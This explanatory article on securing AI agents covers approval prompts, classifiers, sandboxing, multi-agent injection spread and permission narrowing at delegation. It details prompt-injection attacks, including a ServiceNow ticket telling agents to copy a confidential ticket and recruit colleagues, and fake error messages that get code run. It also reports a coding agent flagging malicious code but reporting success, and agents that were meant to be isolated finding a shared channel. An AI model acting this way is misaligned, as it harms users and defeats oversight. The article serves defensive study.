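The screening model flagged all seven unrequested actions, and people then approved 46% of them. People who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. This postponed most decisions until the action came up, when they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

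Eighteen actions may be too few to cause much fatigue, and some of the extra actions, such as phoning the airport, may have seemed helpful. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group that wrote rules, so the groups were not fully randomised. But the result weakens the case for relying solely on reducing the number of prompts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and warns that prompts people click through can create an "illusion of oversight".

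### Letting a classifier decide

In auto mode, Anthropic's alternative, a second model (the classifier) reviews most of the actions that could do harm. The harness allows actions such as reading files or editing them within the project, and sends the rest, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. The classifier runs a quick check first, then a slower one on anything the quick check flags. If it blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

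Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. It blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed, so having both review every command would have caught hardly any more than auto mode alone.

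Its record on real mistakes is less certain. In a test described in Anthropic's earlier article, the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

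In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. This is little evidence of auto mode's own effect, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so an attacker's email can't influence it directly. It also can't determine where a value in a tool call came from, a limitation that Anthropic accepts. If the office assistant used the same design, the classifier would receive a request to pay this week's invoices and then a payment to some account, with nothing to show that the account number came from an unverified email. It could block every payment to an account the employee hadn't named,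 but that would also stop legitimate payments.

The table compares four ways of handling approval.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | What would probably happen to the fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | A person can stop any action | People stop reading the prompts | The employee approves it along with the other invoices |
| List of pre-approved commands | Predictable, with few interruptions | One entry can cover both harmless and harmful uses | It goes through if payments are on the list |
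| Classifier | Doesn't get tired, and can judge unfamiliar actions | Makes mistakes and may lack information | It goes through, because the employee asked for payments |
| Approval by risk level | A person sees only the serious actions | Depends on correct scores and on the person's attention | The employee sees it, and may stop it if the request warns about the account |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reported in May that no product had adopted screening that adapts to risk. Auto mode now comes close because it focuses on irreversible, destructive or outward-facing actions. For the office assistant, approval by risk level is the best of the four if payments to registered accounts go through without a prompt and payments to any other account trigger a warning. The employee would then see so few prompts that each would stand out.

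### Why a command's name is a poor guide

Pre-approving a command makes sense only if the command does much the same thing each time, as a tool that reads the calendar does. Permission to run a general tool such as Python amounts to permission to do nearly anything the machine allows, because the harm depends on the program that Python runs. According to Anthropic, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had pre-approved general commands like this. Auto mode ignores these broad approvals because they would let commands bypass the classifier.

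Less obvious cases include the standard commands for testing code and installing packages, which coding agents need constantly. A test command runs whatever code is in the test files, so an attacker who can change those files controls what the command does. The study of file damage found 31 reports in which the approval prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

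The effect of a command can also depend on where it sends data. A command routinely used to upload code to the team's private store can leak that code if the destination is public. Blocking one command may also leave another route to the same result. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the agent's built-in file tools and its shell commands both reach the same files, so a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

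Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script. Isolation does not depend on this judgment, because it limits what any command can reach, whatever its name.

### Isolation and the failures NVIDIA found

An isolated agent runs in a sandbox, where the operating system or similar software enforces limits on everything the agent starts. The most useful limits cover files, outgoing connections and secrets such as passwords and access tokens.

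NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, spent six months testing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four failures that kept recurring:

1. Too many people could use the agent.
2. Its tools could run arbitrary code.
3. Nothing restricted its outgoing connections.
4. It could read secrets in plain text.

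The article doesn't say how many agents had each failure, so it can't show how common they are elsewhere.

The most frequent problem was agents that held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. The remedy is to let only authorised people use an agent and to match its permissions to those of the person asking.

Limits on file access address part of the second failure. An agent without a command-line tool may still be able to edit configuration files, and another program may later run what the agent wrote there. NVIDIA recommends letting agents write only to a workspace from which nothing can run. If the office assistant only needs to save invoices, it could have one folder for them and no access to the rest of the machine.

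The safest default for outgoing connections is to block all except those to the few destinations the agent needs. This stops malicious code from sending data directly to an attacker's server or letting the attacker control the machine remotely. When such limits were in place, the red team had to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. However, Yan notes that in Claude Code's sandbox, a list of allowed sites blocks nothing unless the developer also turns on a strict setting.

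Blocking connections doesn't protect a secret that the agent can read. In some tests the red team could not get credentials out over the network, so it gradually got the agent to reveal them in the chat. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping secrets in a separate secrets manager, which supplies each one only to the process that needs it. The office assistant could send a payment request to a separate program that holds the bank credential. A fraudster who took over the assistant could then misuse that program while the assistant was running, but couldn't copy the credential and use it elsewhere.

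NVIDIA considers instructions to the model and a second model's judgment too unreliable to be the first line of defence, because its testers regularly got past both. Anthropic recommended running auto mode in an isolated environment when it introduced the feature in *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

### What isolation cannot stop

Isolation software sometimes has flaws that let an agent or an attacker get past its limits. But even a perfect sandbox has to let the agent reach the services it needs, and an attacker can misuse those. If the office assistant is allowed to connect to the company's mail server, it can email a contract to a competitor, because the list of allowed connections doesn't restrict who receives the mail.

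The same is true of the false bank details. The assistant can pay the fraudster without using a forbidden file, a stolen password or an unknown website. It uses the payment service the company gave it for paying suppliers, so the sandbox does not block the transfer.

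## How an attack passes from one agent to another

The services that a sandbox lets the office assistant reach may include another agent. If the assistant can't make payments but can ask a payment agent to make them, a fraudster who deceives the assistant may not have to deceive the payment agent separately.

### Four arrangements of agents

The table shows how developers commonly connect agents. These are typical designs, and a company can configure any of them differently.

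| Arrangement | Who can send to whom | Whose credentials the agents use | What the receiver tends to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | The orchestrator sends out tasks, and each sub-agent reports back to it | Often one user's or one service account's | The task reflects the user's request, and the report is accurate |
| Chain | Each agent sends its output to the next | Often one account for the whole chain | The previous agent did its step correctly |
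| Peers that discover each other | Any agent can ask any other that it finds | Often those of the user who started the work | A colleague's request serves the same user |
| Agents of different organisations | An agent sends tasks to outside agents that accept them | Each agent uses its own organisation's for its own tools | The sender is genuine and has the authority to ask |

Agents from different organisations can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in April 2025. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* explains that each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what the agent can do and where to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and receives updates and a result. For example, a customer-support agent might look up an account through MCP, then use A2A to hand the case to a billing agent that can issue a refund.

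Each agent's memory, tools and reasoning stay private, which protects both companies' data but also means the billing agent can't check what the support agent read before asking for the refund. A common protocol doesn't settle the question of identity either. In *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, Trent (2026) asks whose token reaches the system that has to act on a delegated request.

An outside agent can also be the attacker. The presentation *One Agent to Rule Them All* points out that software may copy the text of an outside agent's card into the delegating agent's instructions, so a malicious agent can plant commands in its card. Unit 42 describes a rogue agent that holds a conversation, adapts to the replies and builds trust over a whole A2A session, which an email can't do. Unit 42 notes that its attack exploits agents' trust in each other, not a flaw in A2A itself.

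### How outside text becomes an internal request

Most attacks that pass between agents don't require a rogue agent. An honest agent reads an attacker's text from an outside source, restates it in its own words and passes it on, and the next agent receives it as an internal request.

Suppose the office assistant is an orchestrator, and one of its sub-agents reads the fraudulent supplier's email. The sub-agent reports that the invoice matches a purchase order, that $4,200 is due on Friday, and that the money should go to the account given in the email. Its report omits the supplier's claim to have changed banks, because its task was to match invoices. The orchestrator then tells a payment agent to send $4,200 to that account. The payment agent receives a routine instruction from inside the company, without the claim about the bank change that might have led it to flag the payment.

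Every agent here has done its job, but each restatement has removed evidence of where the account number came from. Sub-agents often receive their task in the part of the context where a user's request would normally appear, so a model trained to obey users is inclined to follow it. *When Child Inherits* (2026), a study of how an injection spreads through sub-agents, cites earlier work in which models complied with malicious requests from other agents even though they resisted the same requests when injected directly.

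Restating can also stop an attack. A summary may leave out a planted command because the command is irrelevant to the task. Similarly, memory systems that rewrite their entries often lost the trigger phrases in AgentPoison. A false account number is more likely to survive, because the next agent needs an account number to do its work.

### ServiceNow's agents that recruit each other

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published an attack on Now Assist, the AI platform of ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to run their help desks. Now Assist agents can find one another and share work without anyone having designed a workflow for them. Three settings make this possible, and all three were on by default:

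- The underlying model supported agent discovery.
- Agents deployed to the same channel automatically joined the same team.
- Each published agent was visible to the others on its team.

When an agent can't complete a task alone, one component of the platform looks for a suitable colleague and another assigns the work.

Aaron Costello, who then led security research at AppOmni, tested this with two standard agents. One could read and categorise help-desk tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He set up a user account that could create tickets but couldn't open other people's, and used it to file a ticket. In the description, he instructed any agent reading it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so.

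An administrator later asked the first agent to handle the new ticket. The agent read the description and recruited the record-keeping agent, which copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out of the company.

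Unless someone configures them otherwise, both agents run with the permissions of the user who started the interaction, here an administrator. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* is therefore slightly misleading when it describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. The person with few permissions was the ticket's author. The agents differed in their tools, since the first could categorise a ticket but not change one, and discovery removed the protection that this limit would have given.

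ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly (The Hacker News, 2025). The reply is accurate in the narrow sense that the platform enforced its access rules correctly, because the administrator was entitled to read the confidential ticket. But the administrator had asked only for a ticket to be categorised, and AppOmni says that customers often don't realise the platform has put their agents on one team.

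AppOmni recommends requiring a person to supervise any tool that changes records or sends email, and putting agents with powerful tools on separate teams from agents that read outside text. The company sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Still, anyone with a ServiceNow system can check the default settings it describes.

### The experiments of 2025

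*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The attacker controlled only a file or web page that the user asked the agents to look at. Its text imitated an error message and gave a false reason for running a program. The agent that read it reported the error, and the orchestrator then had another agent run the program, which gave the attacker control of the machine.

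The web version of this attack succeeded between 45% and 64% of the time, averaged over the models, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Older prompt injections, which told an agent to do something else, succeeded at most 1% of the time. When a user asked the agents directly to run the malicious code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it, but in the web attack, agents using GPT-4o ran it between 58% and 90% of the time.

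Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering the attacker's request, so that it looks like the output of a trusted agent. Warnings could also get lost between agents. In several runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the coding agent to run the code. In another run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, so the agent that reads files wrote one, and a third agent ran it.

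The tests covered three arrangements of agents in AutoGen. In the first, agents took turns in a fixed order. In the second, an orchestrator chose which agent acted next, and in the third it also kept a record of the task's progress. The reported average success rates for the web attack were 58%, 64% and 58%, but the rates for individual models in the same table average 77%, 70% and 67%. By either set of figures, no arrangement offered much protection.

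In tests of data theft on Crew AI, attacks succeeded more often when the orchestrator was GPT-4o than when it was the smaller GPT-4o-mini, probably because the theft took several steps and the more capable model completed more of them.

The models in these experiments date from 2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The mechanism, in which the orchestrator turned a false error report into an order, depends less on the model, because an orchestrator must act on its sub-agents' reports to be useful.

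### How the arrangement affects the spread

How quickly an attack can spread depends partly on how many hand-offs separate the agents. Suppose there are five agents, and each hand-off happens once, with a 50% chance of passing on a false claim.

| Arrangement | Hand-offs to the farthest agent | Chance that the claim gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can message everyone | 1 | 50% directly, and more if other agents repeat it |
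| Star, starting at the central agent | 1 | 50% |
| Star, starting at an outer agent | 2 | 0.5² = 25% |
| Chain, starting at the first agent | 4 | 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% |

The 50% figure is an illustration, and real hand-offs aren't independent. If one agent accepts a claim, others that run on the same model probably will too. A long chain isn't necessarily safe either, because the agent with permission to make payments may be second in the chain, and the false bank details then need only one hand-off to reach it.

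*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measured spread in these three arrangements, running 20 trials of each with five agents exchanging messages over five rounds. The researchers planted a random, meaningless codeword and counted how many agents had picked it up after each round. They modelled the spread much as epidemiologists model a disease, and found that the model also fitted the broad course of real attacks. Tracing a codeword clearly shows which agents repeat it, but not whether an agent would act on a harmful claim.

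*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) used another measure from epidemiology, the reproduction number *R*₀. This is the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes an error. An error tends to die out if *R*₀ is below 1 and to keep spreading if *R*₀ is above 1. Without a defence, *R*₀ was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring and 1.21 when a few agents had most of the connections. In the simplest model of an outbreak, an *R*₀ of 0.86 means that an error affects 1 / (1 − 0.86), or about seven, agents on average before it dies out.

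That study concerns hallucinations, which are false statements produced by a model, rather than an attacker's commands. It may still apply to the supplier fraud, because the account number also spreads as a false statement. An orchestrator is the kind of well-connected agent that raises *R*₀, so a company should worry more about a false claim that reaches its orchestrator than about one that stays with a single sub-agent.

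Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a system of six agents for analysing financial documents and varied the route of the attack while keeping the system's arrangement the same. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts for each. The table shows how often three groups of attacks made an agent go beyond its permitted role.

| Defence | Through tool results | Between agents | Through the orchestrator's coordination |
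|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Permissions limited by role | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Signed messages with a record of their source | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Those two, plus message filters and monitoring | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Limiting permissions by role reduced the attack's reach by stopping every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool. But it didn't reduce injection between agents, so the attack spread as much as before.

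The 2.8% for signed messages looks too good because, as with MemLineage, a deceived agent still produces a genuine signature. The record of a message's sources could reveal outside influence, but Paul and Nandy describe receivers as rejecting only unsigned messages. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how the tests delivered the attacks.

Paul and Nandy also ran each attack on three older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported the highest of the three rates. They used a fixed set of texts, so an attacker who adapted to the defences might succeed more often than they reported.

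### Instructions that cross between protocols

In October 2026, several news outlets reported on work by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports his claim that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital service and an Indonesian city all fixed the same flaw in their MCP servers. A Russian account, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, lists the security company Rapid7 and the US federal government but not the Indonesian city.

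The flaw is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an internal address that outsiders can't reach. Google's version was in a tool that connects agents to databases. The tool followed web redirects without properly checking whether they led to an internal address. Google's flaw scored 8 out of 10 for severity, while Rapid7's scored 2.7. Google fixed its flaw by restricting the addresses that the tool may contact.

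Mohiuddin presents these cases as part of a wider pattern he calls protocol pivoting, which he defines in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. An injected instruction first makes an agent call an internal service through MCP. The agent then delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust that others place in the first. The second agent can then deal with an outside service under the first agent's identity. Defences that cover each protocol separately would miss the attack's movement between them.

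Markus Vervier, of the security company X41 D-Sec, objects that this is essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about the cause, since the attack starts when a model follows text it should have treated as data. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026), a security analysis of MCP, likewise claims no novelty for prompt injection or the abuse of trust between agents, and argues only that MCP's design amplifies them. For example, MCP servers can ask the client's model to complete a text, which gives a malicious server another way to send the model instructions.

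But a hand-off between agents changes what a company has to defend. With a single agent, a filter can inspect the supplier's email as it arrives. After a hand-off, the receiving agent gets only the first agent's version of the email and may have different permissions. So "protocol pivoting" is a reasonable name for a route that a company should check, even if it isn't a new kind of attack.

The fixes are weaker evidence for the pattern than the headlines imply. Request forgery needs only one deceived agent and one faulty server, so the fixes confirm that the servers had a bug but don't show that instructions spread between agents in those organisations. Mohiuddin's June draft reports results from his scanning tool only on test servers built to contain the flaws, and leaves movement across protocols for further analysis.

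Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, tested whether newer models pass data from one agent to another. An agent read a customer record through MCP and could then message an outside agent through A2A or stop. The records were identical except for the first line, which marked the record as confidential, marked it as public, or was missing. The table shows how many times in 40 trials the agent sent a message containing data copied from the record, for each model and label.

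| Model | Marked confidential | No label | Marked public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that shares a record marked public may be behaving correctly. Sharing it becomes a security problem if an outsider can write the label, because one line of text would then be enough to send customer data to another organisation. The test used ten invented records and one configuration, and it counted only exact copies, so a count of zero doesn't rule out that the agent paraphrased a record.

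In a second experiment, the outside agent falsely claimed that someone had already approved an action and told the first agent to carry it out. In 319 trials, none of the models requested a tool that would change anything. Mahapatra doesn't take this as proof of resistance, because the models made no such requests in the harmless version either, so the test may have been unable to provoke one. The false claim did affect Claude Sonnet 5, which stopped in 95% of the harmless cases but in only 25% of the cases with the false claim, where it often ran a read-only check instead.

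### Does splitting the work improve security?

Developers sometimes recommend dividing work among specialised agents for safety, since an agent with few tools can do little harm. In the case of the supplier's email, the protection depends on what the agents keep separate.

| How the company splits the work | What the false email can do |
|---|---|
| The agents share credentials and trust each other's messages | The same as with one agent |
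| Only the payment agent can pay, but it trusts the agent that reads email | Redirect the payment through an internal request |
| Only the payment agent can pay, and it takes account numbers only from the supplier register | Affect which registered supplier gets paid, or how much |

The best evidence that splitting work between models limits an attack comes from designs such as CaMeL and FIDES, whose quarantined models have no tools. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. ServiceNow's default settings instead widened the reach of an attack by letting an agent with limited tools use those of other agents.

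The experiments don't show that several agents are more vulnerable than one, because neither Triedman and colleagues nor Paul and Nandy tested a single agent with the same task and permissions. A false error message might have fooled a single agent too. In Paul and Nandy's tests, injection between agents succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 43% for ordinary injection through tool results. But a system with several agents faces both risks, because outside text can still deceive the first agent and each hand-off then gives the attack another way to continue.

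Security specialists cited in Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) recommend checking every instruction that a model passes to a tool as if it came from outside the company. This removes the misplaced trust, but a payment agent must still be able to approve legitimate payments, so it needs an independent source to check requests against, such as the employee's original instruction or the supplier register.

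The separation also has to hold in practice. In July 2026, researchers showed that a single editing permission on Google's AI platform was enough to create a rogue agent that could take over every other agent in the same project (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared channel and used it to communicate.

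## Narrowing permissions at each delegation

When the office assistant hands the invoices to a sub-agent, the sub-agent needs permission to at least open the mailbox. Passing on the assistant's own token is simplest, but it would also let the sub-agent make payments. Attenuation avoids this by reducing permissions each time an agent passes them on, so they can never grow.

A record of each delegation shows who passed the work to whom, which helps an investigator after a fraudulent payment. But recording a delegation doesn't narrow permissions, so an agent that only needs to read may still be able to make payments.

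### Records of who delegated to whom

OAuth, the standard that MCP uses for authorisation, has an extension from 2020 called token exchange. An agent that wants to call another service presents its token to the authorisation server and gets a new one for that service. The new token can name both the user and the agents that have acted for the user. If the assistant passed a payment request to a payment agent, the token might contain this:

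```
"sub": "employee",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment agent",
  "act": { "sub": "office assistant" }
}
```

The outer "act" claim names the agent acting now, and the claim nested inside it names the one before.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard treats the earlier names as "informational only" and provides no cryptographic proof of the path. A mailing-list post, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, argues that someone with two genuine tokens could combine their nested steps into a chain that never happened, because the steps don't have to be signed separately. The post is one person's analysis, but it is consistent with the complaint by Prasad and colleagues.

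Several drafts, none of them a finished standard, try to make the record of the delegation path more dependable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad et al., June 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check the path, which differ in whether they disclose every agent in the chain or only some. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a related gap, the lack of a consistent way for different kinds of OAuth token to represent an agent acting for someone.

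Even a perfect record wouldn't narrow the permissions. An authorisation server may issue a narrower token at each exchange, but Muruaga points out that the standard doesn't define how permissions should narrow from one agent to the next.

### Tokens that a holder can restrict but not widen

Some tokens let the holder do the narrowing. They belong to the same tradition as Hardy's capabilities. Macaroons, introduced in 2014, are a well-known example. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and a function *H* that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each restriction produces a new signature from the previous one:

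*σ*₀ = *H*(*K*, token's name)

*σ*₁ = *H*(*σ*₀, "supplier mailbox only")

*σ*₂ = *H*(*σ*₁, "read only")

The token contains its name, the list of restrictions and only the latest signature. Suppose the assistant holds the token with *σ*₁. It can add "read only", compute *σ*₂ and give the result to the sub-agent without asking the issuer. The sub-agent can add further restrictions, but it can't remove "read only", because that would require *σ*₁, which it can't work out from *σ*₂. The service that receives the token knows *K*, so it can recompute the whole series of signatures and check that the last one matches the one in the token.

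Biscuit, a newer design, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without holding the secret needed to create one. This is useful when many services have to accept the same token.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests basing "Delegation Capability Tokens" for agents on either design. In its example, a sub-agent can use a Google Drive server only to read one project's folder. Each agent in a long chain could add restrictions to the token that suit the next agent's part of the work.

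These tokens stop a sub-agent from widening the permissions it receives, but they don't make the assistant narrow those permissions before delegating. If the fraudster's email persuades the assistant to pass on its token unchanged, every signature is still valid. Someone other than the assistant therefore has to decide, or at least check, which permissions it passes on.

### Two proposals and a NIST project

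South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, concentrate on proving whom an agent works for. Their scheme uses three tokens:

- a user ID token, the same kind that people already use to log in
- an agent ID token, which identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limits
- a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to the other two.

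The delegation token specifies what the agent may do and when its authority ends. A service that receives the token can check that a particular person gave this authority to this agent.

South and colleagues want hard limits on resources, such as folders and databases, because ordinary software can enforce them. A user could write "read the invoices, but not the payroll folder", have a language model turn this into formal rules, and review the rules. South and colleagues leave the accuracy of that translation to future work, and warn that the user may miss errors in it.

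In one example of delegation between agents, a project-management agent, Alice, asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data. Alice describes the limits of the request, and Bob replies with a formal version of them, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. Either the user or Alice then approves it. Approval by Alice is weaker because, if an attacker has already deceived Alice, Alice may approve rules that are too broad. When Bob belongs to another company, the user also depends on that company to enforce the rules.

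Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further on attenuation with a framework that requires a delegating agent to issue a permission covering only what the smaller task needs. "Meta-permissions" would also govern which permissions an agent may grant to others. For example, an agent that is good at matching invoices but poor at judging whether another agent is trustworthy would have to ask an outside verifier before delegating.

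They found little support for this in the protocols agents used at the time. MCP gave a caller full use of a tool, with no built-in way to pass on read-only access. Their proposed extensions are illustrations for developers, not a finished protocol.

NIST is still asking how agents should receive authority on someone's behalf, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raised these questions in a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They listed existing standards that a demonstration project might use, including OAuth and MCP, and said the project would eventually produce a practice guide. The first phase would cover agents inside companies but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't settle how a company should delegate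 to a supplier's agent.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk for 10 November, still describes the project as planned.

### The narrowing rule in Bounded Agents

Muruaga's system, APC, takes the decision away from the agents. The gateway outside the model computes each agent's permissions when another agent delegates to it. A scope has four parts, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*):

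- *R*, the resources an agent may use
- *A*, the types of action it may take
- *D*, the classes of data it may handle
- *X*, the pairs of actions that nobody may combine in one session.

When an agent delegates, the gateway combines the agent's scope *S*₁ with *S*₂, a profile of what the receiving agent's role may need:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The receiver gets a permission only if both scopes include it, but a prohibition applies if either scope includes it.

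The table applies this to the invoices. The orchestrator is the office assistant, and its column shows its scope after the gateway combines the employee's scope with the orchestrator's role.

| | Employee | Orchestrator | Role profile for an invoice reader | Invoice reader's actual scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Mailbox, supplier files, supplier register, payment service, payroll | Mailbox, supplier files, supplier register, payment service | Mailbox, supplier files, contract archive | Mailbox, supplier files |
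| Actions | Read, edit, send, pay | Read, send, pay | Read | Read |
| Data | Internal, confidential, personal | Internal, confidential | Internal | Internal |
| Forbidden pairs | Edit and pay | Edit and pay, read and send | None | Edit and pay, read and send |

The reader's general-use profile includes the contract archive, but the reader can't open the archive because the employee can't. If the fraudster's email leads the reader to attempt a payment, the gateway blocks it because "pay" isn't among the reader's permitted actions.

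The forbidden pairs have no effect within the reader's scope, since it can only read. They still apply across agents, because the gateway keeps one history for the whole session. Once the reader has read a file, the orchestrator can't send anything out, so it can't get around the rule by having a sub-agent do the reading.

Recomputing and signing a scope typically took 0.015 milliseconds in Muruaga's tests, and the gateway does it only once per delegation. Writing accurate role profiles takes more work. If the invoice reader's profile included "pay", the intersection would keep that permission, because the orchestrator has it too.

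### Why the blast radius cannot grow

Each resource *r* has a score, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1. It reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, how hard damage would be to undo, and how sensitive the data is. With Muruaga's default weights, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a customer's personal record 0.72.

A session also has a budget for these scores, and every action uses some of it. Let *β*(max) be an agent's ceiling and *β*(spent) the amount already used. The agent's maximum blast radius is the set of resources that its scope includes and that it can still afford:

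*BR* = *R* ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ *β*(max) − *β*(spent)}

Muruaga proves that a sub-agent's *BR* is always contained in its parent's:

1. The sub-agent's resources come from an intersection with the parent's, so they include nothing that the parent lacks.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than the parent's.
3. The sub-agent inherits everything the parent has spent, so its spending is at least as high.
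4. A ceiling that is no higher, minus spending that is no lower, leaves no more than the parent has left.
5. Any resource that the sub-agent can afford is therefore one the parent can afford, and by step 1 the parent also has permission to use it.

The same reasoning applies when the sub-agent delegates again, and so on down the chain.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. By default, Muruaga sets each sub-agent's ceiling at 70% of its parent's. Suppose the orchestrator has a ceiling of 1.00 and has used 0.65.

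| Agent | Ceiling | Spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Sub-agent that inherits the spending | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Sub-agent that starts from zero | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

A sub-agent that started from zero could open the shared document at 0.40, which is more than the orchestrator has left in its budget. A deceived orchestrator could then get a fresh budget each time it delegated. The middle row shows the drawback of preventing this, since that sub-agent doesn't have enough budget even for a calendar entry. Under the default, an orchestrator that has used 70% of its budget has nothing left to delegate.

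The proof shows only that the blast radius doesn't grow. The radius may stay the same at every step if the role profiles grant broad permissions. The proof also depends on sensible scores.

Muruaga tested his implementation on 99 scenarios with delegation chains two to eight steps long. They covered 20 kinds of attack, such as a sub-agent claiming extra permissions, an exhausted budget, and forbidden actions split between agents. The correct decision was to allow the action in 23 scenarios and refuse it in 76, and the gateway decided correctly every time. This is good evidence that the code follows the rules, but Muruaga wrote the rules, the code and the scenarios, so the tests provide little evidence about attacks he didn't think of. No software has checked the proof, though it is short enough to follow by hand.

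### Two agents on one budget

The proof compares each agent with its parent, not with the other agents the parent has created. Suppose the orchestrator may pay out up to $10,000 today and gives each of two payment agents a $6,000 invoice. If each agent receives its own copy of the $10,000 limit, both payments pass and the company pays out $12,000, which is $2,000 over the limit. The proof still holds because neither agent had a higher limit than the orchestrator.

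The gateway must keep one shared total and update it before each payment goes out. Muruaga requires the gateway to count spending before an action runs, which would prevent the overspend if both agents draw on the same count. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks the limits on the individual transaction and the total, and reserves the amount, in a single indivisible step. Only then does it issue a single-use credential. The first agent's request would reserve $6,000, and the second would fail because only $4,000 would be left.

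The orchestrator could instead give each agent $5,000 in advance. The agents would then need no shared count, but neither could pay its $6,000 invoice. Reservations avoid leaving that money unused, but they require a central service to be running whenever an agent pays.

### Credentials from somewhere else

Narrowing limits only the authority an agent receives through the delegation chain. If the invoice reader has its own password for the payment service, perhaps left in its settings from an earlier job, it can pay without going through the gateway. Its scope would still be "read", and the proof would still be correct about the permissions the gateway controls.

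Within one company, the remedy is to remove such passwords and make the gateway the only route to the tools. Muruaga's guarantees assume this arrangement. A company can't impose it on another company's agent, which uses its own credentials for its own systems, but it can limit the data and money it sends to that agent. Tomašev and colleagues point to AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments, in which a signed mandate caps how much an agent may spend. The cap limits the company's loss even if the company knows nothing about the outside agent's other permissions.

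### Several compromised agents

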